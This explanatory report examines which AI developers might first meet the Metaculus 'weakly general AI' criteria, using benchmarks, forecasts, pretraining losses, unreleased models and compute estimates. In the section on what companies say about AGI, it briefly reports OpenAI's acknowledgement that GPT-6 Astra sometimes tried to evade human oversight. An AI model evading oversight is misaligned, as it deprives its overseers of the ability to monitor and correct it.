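# Which companies might first reach weakly general AI, and how racing for it affects safety investment

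## Weakly general AI: the four tests and which have been passed

Weakly general AI is a forecasting term for a single AI system that can pass four fixed tests. The system has to hold a typed conversation that judges cannot tell from a person's, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do school mathematics from pictures of the exam pages, and learn an old video game. The term comes from Metaculus, an online platform that combines volunteers' forecasts into a community estimate. About 1,800 people have forecast when such a system will appear.

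Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a higher bar than weakly general AI. It usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ on which tasks count and whether the system needs a body. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concluded that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. The society published it a week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president said the model might turn out to mark the arrival of AGI, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Metaculus term is appealing because, at least on paper, anyone can check whether a system meets it.

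The companies that could reach weakly general AI first are the leading developers, which train general-purpose models at or near the best current level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They all depend on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. A developer with more compute can train larger models, try more ideas in parallel and let a finished model reason for longer before it answers.

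Safety investment is the staff, compute, money and time that a developer devotes to finding and reducing the harm its models could do. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities and behaviour before release. The same researchers and chips could be working on the next model instead, and a rival may launch while testing is under way. This leads to the worry that a race to an early milestone will reduce safety work.

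### The criteria

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened the Metaculus question on 18 January 2020. A typical college-educated person should find all four tests easy, according to its terms. To count, a system must do the following:

1. Reliably pass for a person in a Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human, at the standard set for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize.
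2. Score 90% or more on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the WinoGrande data set, or on a comparable set where people score at least 90%.
3. Reach the 75th percentile of that year's human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college admission exam, from about 2015 to 2020. The system may see only images of the exam pages, and its training data may contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Other mathematics problems are fair game. In 2016 the required score was 600 out of 800.
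4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms on the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

A single system must pass all four tests. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for instance, or report its progress and name the objects on the screen while it plays a video game. This rule is meant to exclude a bundle of specialist programs behind a common front end. It was a serious obstacle in 2020, because no program could both play Atari games and talk. General models now read text and images, write, and operate software, so little of the obstacle remains.

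### Conversation and pronouns

The Loebner Prize was an annual contest in which judges exchanged typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden program and tried to tell which was which. No program ever won its silver medal, which was for fooling the judges in text alone, and the contest lapsed after 2019. It tested imitation more than intelligence, because judges could recognize a program that answered faster or knew more than any person.

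GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, has the best claim to a first pass. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a model side by side and then pick the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular human persona, participants picked it as the person 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

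It is less clear whether this meets the Metaculus wording. Five minutes is a short interrogation, the result depended on the persona instruction, and the wording sets no numerical threshold for "reliably". People who have debated the question also point out that developers train their models to refuse certain requests, so a judge can ask how to make a chemical weapon and look for a polite lecture that few human contestants would give. A very capable model could keep failing for that reason alone. To pass against determined judges, somebody would have to set up a model specifically to impersonate a person, and the leading developers have little commercial reason to do that. This is a serious obstacle to a formal pass but weak evidence about ability, given how much one persona instruction changed the results.

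The Winograd test measures common sense. In the standard example, a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the reader has to say what "it" refers to. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. WinoGrande, from 2019, contains about 44,000 problems of this kind, which its makers filtered to remove those that word associations alone would solve. People get about 94% right.

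Models tuned for this one task scored above 90% within a couple of years. Among general models, OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4 in March 2023, just short of the threshold, and Google reported about 91% for PaLM 2 two months later, which probably makes PaLM 2 the first general model to pass. People could dispute whether models had seen the test items on the web, or what "robust" requires, but few do, and this is the least contested of the four tests.

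### The SAT

GPT-4 also exceeded the required SAT score by a wide margin. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that it scored 700 out of 800, around the 89th percentile. The two conditions attached to the score are harder to satisfy. One is that, under the Metaculus terms, the model may receive only images of the exam pages. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the questions mostly as text, with images where a question needed them. Later models routinely read page images, so they can meet this condition in practice.

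Current leading models have very probably exceeded the limit of nine SAT exams in the training data. Past papers and practice tests are all over the internet, and developers train on enormous amounts of web text without publishing lists of what was in it. An outsider could not show that a model met the limit. A developer could show it only by opening its data to an audit or by training a model with the exams removed, and is unlikely to do either to settle a forecasting question.

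The clause is meant to stop a system from passing by memory. Results on harder mathematics are better evidence on this point than any SAT score. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. A system that can do that does not need remembered answers to school algebra. The purpose of the SAT test was therefore met long ago, but whether any major model meets its literal terms is still open. A separate Metaculus question, *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT*, closed with the community forecast at 70%. It was still unresolved in December 2024, about 21 months after GPT-4's score, though its deadline had only just arrived.

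### *Montezuma's Revenge*

Of the four tests, the video game has gone unbeaten the longest. The player steers an explorer through a pyramid of 24 rooms, collecting keys and avoiding skulls and pits. Points are so rare that a program that learns by pressing buttons at random and repeating whatever scores will almost never reach the first key, which leaves it almost nothing to learn from. When DeepMind's DQN program learned dozens of Atari games from raw pixels in 2015, it scored zero on this one. The game tests whether a system can explore and plan when it gets almost no feedback.

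The 100-hour limit makes it a test of learning speed as well. An Atari console draws 60 frames a second, so 100 hours is 21.6 million frames. The usual training run in Atari research is 200 million frames, or about 926 hours, and the programs that eventually did well on *Montezuma's Revenge* tended to need billions. A specialist program could therefore master the game and still far exceed the limit.

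Forecasters badly overestimated how far this specialist work would progress. Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021) covered the best score that a program without built-in knowledge of the game would reach by February 2023. The median forecast was 1.08 million points, and forecasters gave a 25% chance of a score below 137,400. The actual best score was 43,791. Progress had nearly stopped, and the later advances in game play came from general models not designed for Atari.

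AI systems improved quickly at playing video games. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blogger's trial of an OpenAI agent that operates a computer through the screen, found that the agent struggled with spatial relationships. The blogger thought the Metaculus question had been settled in spirit since 2020 and remained open only because of the Atari test and the requirement that a single system pass every test. By mid-2026 general models were finishing *Pokémon* games, according to the scorecard of AI predictions in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

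ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tested Astra on small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. About 500 members of the public had played the same games. On 96% of the levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it needed about half as many. The 100-hour limit was meant to capture a similar ability, learning an unfamiliar game from little experience, and Astra does this better than most people.

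However, the terms require the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, not the ARC games. A model that reasons before it acts would also play differently from a person, because the game would be paused while it worked out the next move.

Whether such a run would meet the terms depends on what "real-time play" means. If a model makes one decision per second of the game and thinks for ten seconds before each, an hour of game time takes eleven hours to play. If the limit is on experience of the game, only the one hour counts. The words "the equivalent of" favour this lenient reading, since they suggest that forecasters should convert frames into hours and ignore how fast the computer ran. On a stricter reading, the game must keep running while the model thinks, because a person playing in real time has to jump before the skull arrives, the original console had no pause button, and freezing the action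 makes the game easier. The lenient reading fits the purpose of the limit better, but the strict one is closer to what most people would call playing in real time, so a ruling could go either way.

A player can finish a level without visiting every room, so finishing a level would not by itself show that a system had explored all 24. Astra has almost certainly read walkthroughs of the game, which dates from 1984. This should not disqualify it, because the terms restrict what the system may see while it plays but, unlike the SAT clause, do not restrict what it may have read beforehand.

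The one-system rule also requires deciding what counts as the system, because a model plays through a harness, the software that passes it the screen and carries out its moves. The AGI Society notes that Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC games with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. A harness that only stores the model's own notes seems compatible with the rule, but one that tracked the explorer's position or planned routes would not be.

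### Whether the question has resolved

The Metaculus question was still open in late July 2026, before Astra's release, and it is unclear whether it has resolved since. General models seem to have the abilities that all four tests were meant to measure, though the evidence for the Atari game is indirect. No single system has been shown to formally pass all four. Even with more capable models, a formal pass would still require a proper contest for the conversation test, an audit of training data for the SAT test, and a run through all 24 rooms and a decision about pauses for the Atari test.

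### The moving date

The forecast date has moved a great deal since 2020, and not always in the direction that progress in AI would suggest. The Decoder once reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years sooner than the forecast made in early 2020. The Metaculus date was 18 October 2025 when someone opened the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. One user bet on "no", citing *Montezuma's Revenge* and the one-system rule. Both dates passed without a resolution.

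| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Middle half of the forecast | Median for the stronger AGI question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2024 | December 2026 to February 2027 | 20 November 2025 to 4 December 2029 | n/a |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | n/a | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 11 November 2026 to March 2032 | February 2033 |
| By 26 July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 | 8 November 2030 |

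Around the end of 2024, the median forecast was for about the start of 2027. The table's first row shows the middle half of a Metaculus forecast whose median was 7 February 2027. By June 2026 the median date had become well over a year later, even though models had improved enormously.

Much of that slippage is arithmetic, because when a date passes without a resolution, the probability assigned to it has to move to later dates. The earlier forecast put 25% on a resolution by 20 November 2025. Once that day had passed with the question open, 75% of the original probability was left. The new median is the date that splits this in half, which is the 62.5% point of the original forecast (25% + 37.5%). That point is halfway, in probability, between the old median and the old upper quartile of 4 December 2029. If the probability between them was spread evenly, it falls in early July 2028. The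 figure in June 2026 was 23 June 2028. The close match is partly luck, since the even spread is an assumption and people do change their minds, but it shows that the date could have slipped this far without anyone losing confidence in AI.

The forecast for the stronger question moved the other way. Between October 2025 and June 2026, its median date moved about four months earlier, while the date for weakly general AI moved eight months later. If both forecasts were tracking capability, the easier milestone would hardly get further away as the harder one got closer. The divergence makes sense if the remaining obstacle to the weaker milestone was by then mostly the question's detailed requirements, which involve a contest nobody holds, data nobody discloses, and a 40-year-old game that developers had little reason to test their systems on. The question's full title requires a system to be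 "devised, tested, and publicly announced", and testing lagged behind the other two steps.

Some forecasters may not have read the question's terms and may be forecasting their own idea of AGI. The median would then mix forecasts of two different things, which is a reason to be wary of treating the date as precise. In the weeks before 26 July 2026, the median moved earlier again by more than nine months, and the median for the stronger question moved earlier by more than two years. This looks like a general change of view about the pace of progress.

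### The stronger question

That stronger question drops the word "weakly" and has harder tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus terms, includes a two-hour Turing test in which participants can send images and audio files as well as text. The test is adversarial, meaning the judges are instructed to try to expose the machine. The system must also do well on expert-level questions across dozens of subjects and on interview-style programming problems. Finally, it must control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions.

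The robot requirement accounts for much of the difference. Weakly general AI requires no physical skill beyond using a joystick, and every task in it is short, so a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to complete a long project at work. But a system that could do every desk job in a company would fail the stronger question if it lacked dexterity, and would still count as "not yet AGI" long after it had changed the economy. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected a gap of just over three years between the two milestones, down from more than five and a half in October 2025.

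## Where the leading developers stand

At the start of December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had the strongest released models, with Anthropic ahead by a few weeks at most. Google had been level with OpenAI on one index in October, before OpenAI's latest release. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed by about three months, and Amazon's best model by about six. The top models all seem to have the abilities that the four tests for weakly general AI target, so these gaps may have little effect on who passes first. The gaps matter more for harder milestones and for how much pressure each company feels from the others.

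The table below gives the main scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, produces the first two indices. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) quotes the October scores on its Intelligence Index, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses its Progress Index, which allows comparisons over time. AECI is Anthropic's in-house version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's set of games without instructions. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and each company calculates it on its own text. Anthropic published its AECI and loss figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by its chief science officer. The table takes these figures from a Chinese news report on the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

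| Model | Intelligence Index, 23 October 2026 | Progress Index, 3 December 2026 | AECI, 4 December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | Pretraining loss, company's own scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | n/a | 368 | 179.4 | n/a | 0.237 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 58 | n/a | 177.4 | n/a | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 53 | n/a | 174.6 | n/a | 0.248 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | n/a | n/a | 176.4 | n/a | 0.761 |
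| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 53 | n/a | n/a | 62.7% or 99.9% | about 0.78 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 53 | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 55 | 337 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Ergo (Amazon) | n/a | 323 | n/a | n/a | n/a |

### Composite indices

A composite index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into one number. Much like an IQ score, Epoch's index uses a statistical model to estimate a single underlying ability that would account for a system's scores across all the tests.

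One way to turn a score gap into months is to look up when the leader first reached the follower's current score. The other is to divide the gap by the yearly rate of improvement. For AECI, dprkay (2026) used a trend of 29 points a year in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

At that rate, the three points between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra amount to a lead of about five weeks. This may overstate Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* that the two companies' best public models tied at about 174 on Epoch's own index in late November.

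One launch can erase a lead of five weeks or less. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it said the model outperformed every rival. Seven weeks later, Opus 5.5 led Astra by five points on the Intelligence Index.

Converting points into months also assumes steady progress, but progress has not been steady. The evaluation nonprofit METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). When progress is faster, the same gap in points represents fewer months.

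A one-point gain on Epoch's index does not represent a fixed increase in capability either. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares this to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. An apparent acceleration can therefore come partly from the choice of tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on other measures, but none on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests this is because recent training has not concentrated on that way of working.

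The companies' ranking can also change with the test. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, Moonshot reported 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. On a test of 3D design with tools, Astra scored 95.9% and Kimi 92.7%. These figures appear in 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Chinese article on the Kimi launch.

### Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI

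Google is the third company at the front. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, wrote in October that people had considered Google out of the running until it released Gemini 4 Argon. Argon's index score of 53 matched those of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Observers have called on Google to publish its pretraining losses, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Without them, outsiders know less about Google's unreleased models than about OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

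Meta looks much closer to the front on GDPval-AA than on other tests. GDPval-AA compares models on real work tasks and gives them Elo ratings, as in chess. In October, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had 1,866 points, Meta's Muse Wonder 1,857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 1,846. Under the usual Elo formula, a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, so Meta was practically level with Anthropic. On the broader Intelligence Index, however, Muse Wonder was below Kimi (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

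Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, is the best American model that anyone can download. On 3 December, its Progress Index score matched a level that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, is the hardest to place. None of its models is among the five whose October scores Willison quoted, and 佘 describes only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as taking turns in the lead. Its claim to be a contender rests more on its data centres than on its models.

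### Chinese developers and the open-weight lag

The leading Chinese developers mostly publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. Raschka estimated how far such open-weight models are behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first day when a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its Progress Index score. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December.

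When Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. It grew to 93 days over the next 29 days because no better open model appeared. The lag grows by a day each day and drops suddenly at each strong release, so launch-day figures show it at its lowest. At launch, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Ergo 175 days. These launch-day lags, which start in 2024, have not clearly narrowed.

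Gaps in index points are even less stable. Before Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model was 12 points behind the best closed one on the Intelligence Index, and Artificial Analysis expected the new model to cut the gap to three. By 4 December it was back to 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). New closed models probably account for much of the change, but Artificial Analysis also changes the tests between versions of the index, which is why Raschka avoided using the index for comparisons over time.

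Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that no single set of benchmarks can measure the gap across several years, because each benchmark reflects the concerns of its period. An old test that every current model passes will show no gap. A Mozilla report put the Chinese models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. That is close to Raschka's estimate, so three to four months seems a fair reading of the public evidence for late 2026.

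Chinese developers follow closely, but it is less clear whether they could take the lead. Critics attribute much of their progress to distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can help a developer catch up, but it cannot easily take one past the model it copies. 佘 notes that Moonshot improved Kimi after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation, and that Moonshot credits the improvement to its own changes to the model's design. This is some evidence against the critics, but it shows only that Moonshot can keep up with less copying, since Kimi still scored below Opus 5.5.

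### Length of tasks

METR measures the length of software tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, cites Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes as of January 2026.

A lead in time horizon is easier to convert into months than a lead on an index, because horizons have tended to double at regular intervals. The lead in months is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the two models. METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months, but for models since 2024 it is about three and a half, according to *METR Time Horizons*, another LessWrong post. A model with twice its rival's horizon would be seven months ahead on the old trend and about three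 and a half months ahead on the new one.

The choice of trend matters even more in forecasts. After eleven months of growth from Opus 4.5's figure, the horizon in December 2026 would be about 14 hours on the slow trend and about 43 hours on the fast one.

Time horizons also tend to overstate models' abilities, because METR's tasks are easier to check than most real work. Redwood Research guessed in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from around November 2025, that horizons for engineering tasks inside an AI company were about half of METR's figures. Long tasks are also expensive to create and to time with human experts, so measurement gets harder as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder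 to measure. Small differences in horizon between two leading models are therefore weak evidence of which company is ahead.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 can no longer measure how far apart the leading developers are, because GPT-6 Astra has scored 99.9%, which leaves almost no room for a higher score.

Scores on it also depend heavily on the harness, which accounts for the 37-point gap between Astra's two results. ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses. The standard one allows a fair comparison between companies, and the other shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it.

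The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) found an even larger effect in August. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% by itself and 100% inside AVO, NVIDIA's agent system, where it completed all 183 levels of 25 games. AVO gives the model a lasting memory, tools, and a supervisor program that steps in when progress stalls.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, replied that the result covered only the public set, and NVIDIA's post also describes it as public-set performance. Anyone can study the public games and adjust an agent until it does well on them. Astra's scores come from a semi-private set that ARC Prize does not publish, so they are better evidence that a system can learn an unfamiliar game. NVIDIA's result still shows how much a company can gain by building software around someone else's model. A team like that could be the first to formally pass the tests for weakly general AI, if its software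 did not break the one-system rule.

ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize said when it launched them that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

### Pretraining loss

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. In later stages, they train it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures only the first stage.

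In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains how a model's loss is calculated, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. Researchers repeat this for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results to get the loss, also called log-perplexity. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 37% over the text. A loss of 0.761 raises this to about 47%.

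OpenAI released its loss record on 22 November, in an article by its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI tested on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Parekh read these approximate values from the chart:

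- GPT-3.5: 0.99
- GPT-4: 0.91
- GPT-5.3-Codex: 0.87
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.83
- GPT-6 Astra: 0.78
- GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.76
- an unreleased model: 0.73

Pachocki links falling loss to new abilities, such as useful coding and then, below a loss of 0.8, expert cybersecurity and breakthrough mathematics. Nobody knew in advance which ability would appear at which loss.

Pretraining loss is now falling much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR puts the speed-up at about four to ten times, according to 机器之心. Parekh's figure is about fifteen because he compared 2026 with only the three years before it, when loss hardly moved.

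One explanation is that AI has begun to speed up OpenAI's research. Another is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then, around March 2026, applied the research it had accumulated all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from that time in similar terms.

The measurement itself may also be flawed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and that the code sample is small. He doubts that this explains the curve's shape, and a tokenization change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could hardly explain a bend in 2026.

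Anthropic's figures fit the catching-up explanation better. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, its models' loss fell from 0.313 to 0.250, or about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2 in November, it fell at about 0.022 a year, with most of the drop after August. Including Anthropic's unreleased November model raises the recent rate to about 0.043 a year, roughly double the old one. A general acceleration from AI-assisted research should have shown up strongly at both companies, but Anthropic's was much smaller than OpenAI's. The comparison covers only a handful of models, though, and the two companies measured loss on different text.

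Because the losses were measured on different text, they also can't be compared directly between companies. Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 does not make it three times better at prediction than GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a loss of 0.761. Loss can show how far a company has moved from its own earlier models, but converting that difference into time depends on the assumed rate of progress. The gap of 0.029 between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's unreleased model represents about ten weeks of progress at the rate since February, or 16 months at the earlier rate.

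Loss also doesn't measure the effects of training after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of about 0.90, but their AECI scores were 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss (0.876) than o3 but also a much lower AECI score (137). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Yet it scored 312 points higher on GDPval-AA, enough to win about 86% of comparisons with Kimi K3.

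Ivanov estimated the size of this effect in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores did (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave similarly, a company could make about half the usual progress without improving pretraining. Loss is therefore most useful as an early sign of how strong a company's next products could be.

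### Unreleased models and restricted launches

Public rankings understate how capable the leading companies' best models are, because the companies finish models well before releasing them. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, the latest of which is the strongest that Anthropic uses internally.

| Anthropic model | Date in 2026 | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
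| Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

By September, Anthropic had a model that scored higher than Fable 5.2, the best one it was selling in November, so the public was at least two months behind. The latest internal model is 6.9 AECI points above Fable 5.2. That gap is nearly three months of progress at 29 points a year, or about two months at the pace of the three unreleased models, which improved at about 42 points a year.

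OpenAI's gap, measured by loss, is similar at about ten weeks. But nobody outside the companies can say which has the stronger internal model, because Anthropic has no AECI score for OpenAI's internal model and the two companies' losses are on different scales. Outsiders could not detect a difference of a month or two in either direction, and that difference could be larger than the public lead.

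Raschka also points out that companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models. If Anthropic's internal models are two to three months ahead of its released ones, Kimi K3.1 Pro is five to six months behind the best model known to exist. Moonshot may also have stronger unreleased models, so comparing its public model with Anthropic's internal ones probably exaggerates the difference in what the two companies can build.

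Some launches are also partial. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited number of organizations, with paying ChatGPT subscribers to follow, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying users in October but held back the weights until 4 November. It also deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits for security flaws, so the public version is less capable than what Moonshot can build.

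The Metaculus question on weakly general AI requires a public announcement, so the date it records could be months after a company first has a qualifying system. During that time, a rival that watched only public releases might underestimate how far behind it was.

### What the companies say about AGI

OpenAI has come closest to saying that AGI is here, with Brockman's welcome to "the AGI era" at the Astra launch in September. He did not cite a test the model had passed to qualify as AGI, and ARC Prize assessed the same model more cautiously. OpenAI was trying to retake the technical lead from Anthropic and planning a stock-market listing, so it had commercial reasons to describe Astra this way. In its launch material, OpenAI also acknowledged that the model sometimes tried to evade human oversight.

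Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI". In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. They would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as a remote worker does, and work for days or weeks without help. Anthropic also expected that the computers used to train such a system could run millions of copies of it. This standard is far above weakly general AI. It also demands more intellectual ability than the stronger Metaculus question, although it does not require control of a robot.

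Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, made this description testable. Powerful AI should be able to do three things with virtually no human help: conduct AI research, do the remote scientific research of most companies, and carry out most remote white-collar jobs. The forecast would have failed if AI clearly could do none of these by the start of July 2027. Redwood's author put the chance of such AI arriving by early 2027 at about 6%.

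His main objection was that progress would have to be much faster than the trend. METR's data in late 2025 suggested that by the end of 2026, models would complete 16-hour tasks half the time and three-hour tasks 80% of the time. He worked backwards from Anthropic's date and found that AI would need to make the company's research engineers about five times faster by September 2026 and automate almost all of their work by December.

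He also considered what might break the trend. AI could speed up its own development, but he thought a large speedup would come only once AI was more capable. He thought trend-breaking discoveries in software automation happened about once a decade, and he doubted that better reinforcement learning, in which models learn from trial and error, would arrive in time. He had more sympathy for the simpler argument that models had gone from almost no ability to work as software agents to decent ability in about 18 months, so another 18 might be enough to automate engineering.

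Redwood's author also counted Anthropic's record against it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by some time between June and September 2025, and the author judged that this had not happened. He added that the share of code AI writes is a poor guide to its usefulness. Anthropic's employees were reporting speed-ups of only 20–40% when AI probably wrote most of the code they committed.

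The evidence since then has moved towards Anthropic. OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's index scores have both improved faster than their earlier trends, and OpenAI's newest models have done the breakthrough mathematics that Anthropic's description called for. The 6% estimate predates these results and now looks too low. Even so, a 1.9-fold acceleration on an index is much less than a fivefold increase in engineers' speed, and models that prove difficult theorems may still be unable to run a research programme alone. Kaplan wrote in his December article that developers must avoid self-improvement without human oversight, which suggests that people still had a substantial part in Anthropic's research then.

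## Compute, money and researchers as sources of a lead

At the end of 2025 OpenAI probably had nearly one and a half times as much compute as Anthropic, yet a year later Anthropic had slightly stronger public models. Compute matters a great deal, but a lead also depends on how a developer uses it. A developer raises money, spends it on chips and electricity, and divides the chips between customers and research. Its researchers then use their share to find ways to improve the next model. A company with a smaller budget can narrow the gap if it gives research a larger share or learns more from each experiment.

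### How much compute each developer has

The best public estimates of compute come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Their unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Developer | Compute in December 2025, millions of H100-equivalents (90% range) | Who owns the chips | Main chips | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
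| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Nvidia | Customers and investors |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google | Google's TPUs | Google's other businesses |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Cloud companies, mainly Amazon and Google | Amazon's Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia | Customers and investors |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Meta | Nvidia | Meta's other businesses |
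| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | SpaceX | Nvidia | SpaceX, which also rents out chips |

The figure for OpenAI is fairly reliable because the company has disclosed its data centres' power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that a separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bills gives almost the same result, 1.64 million.

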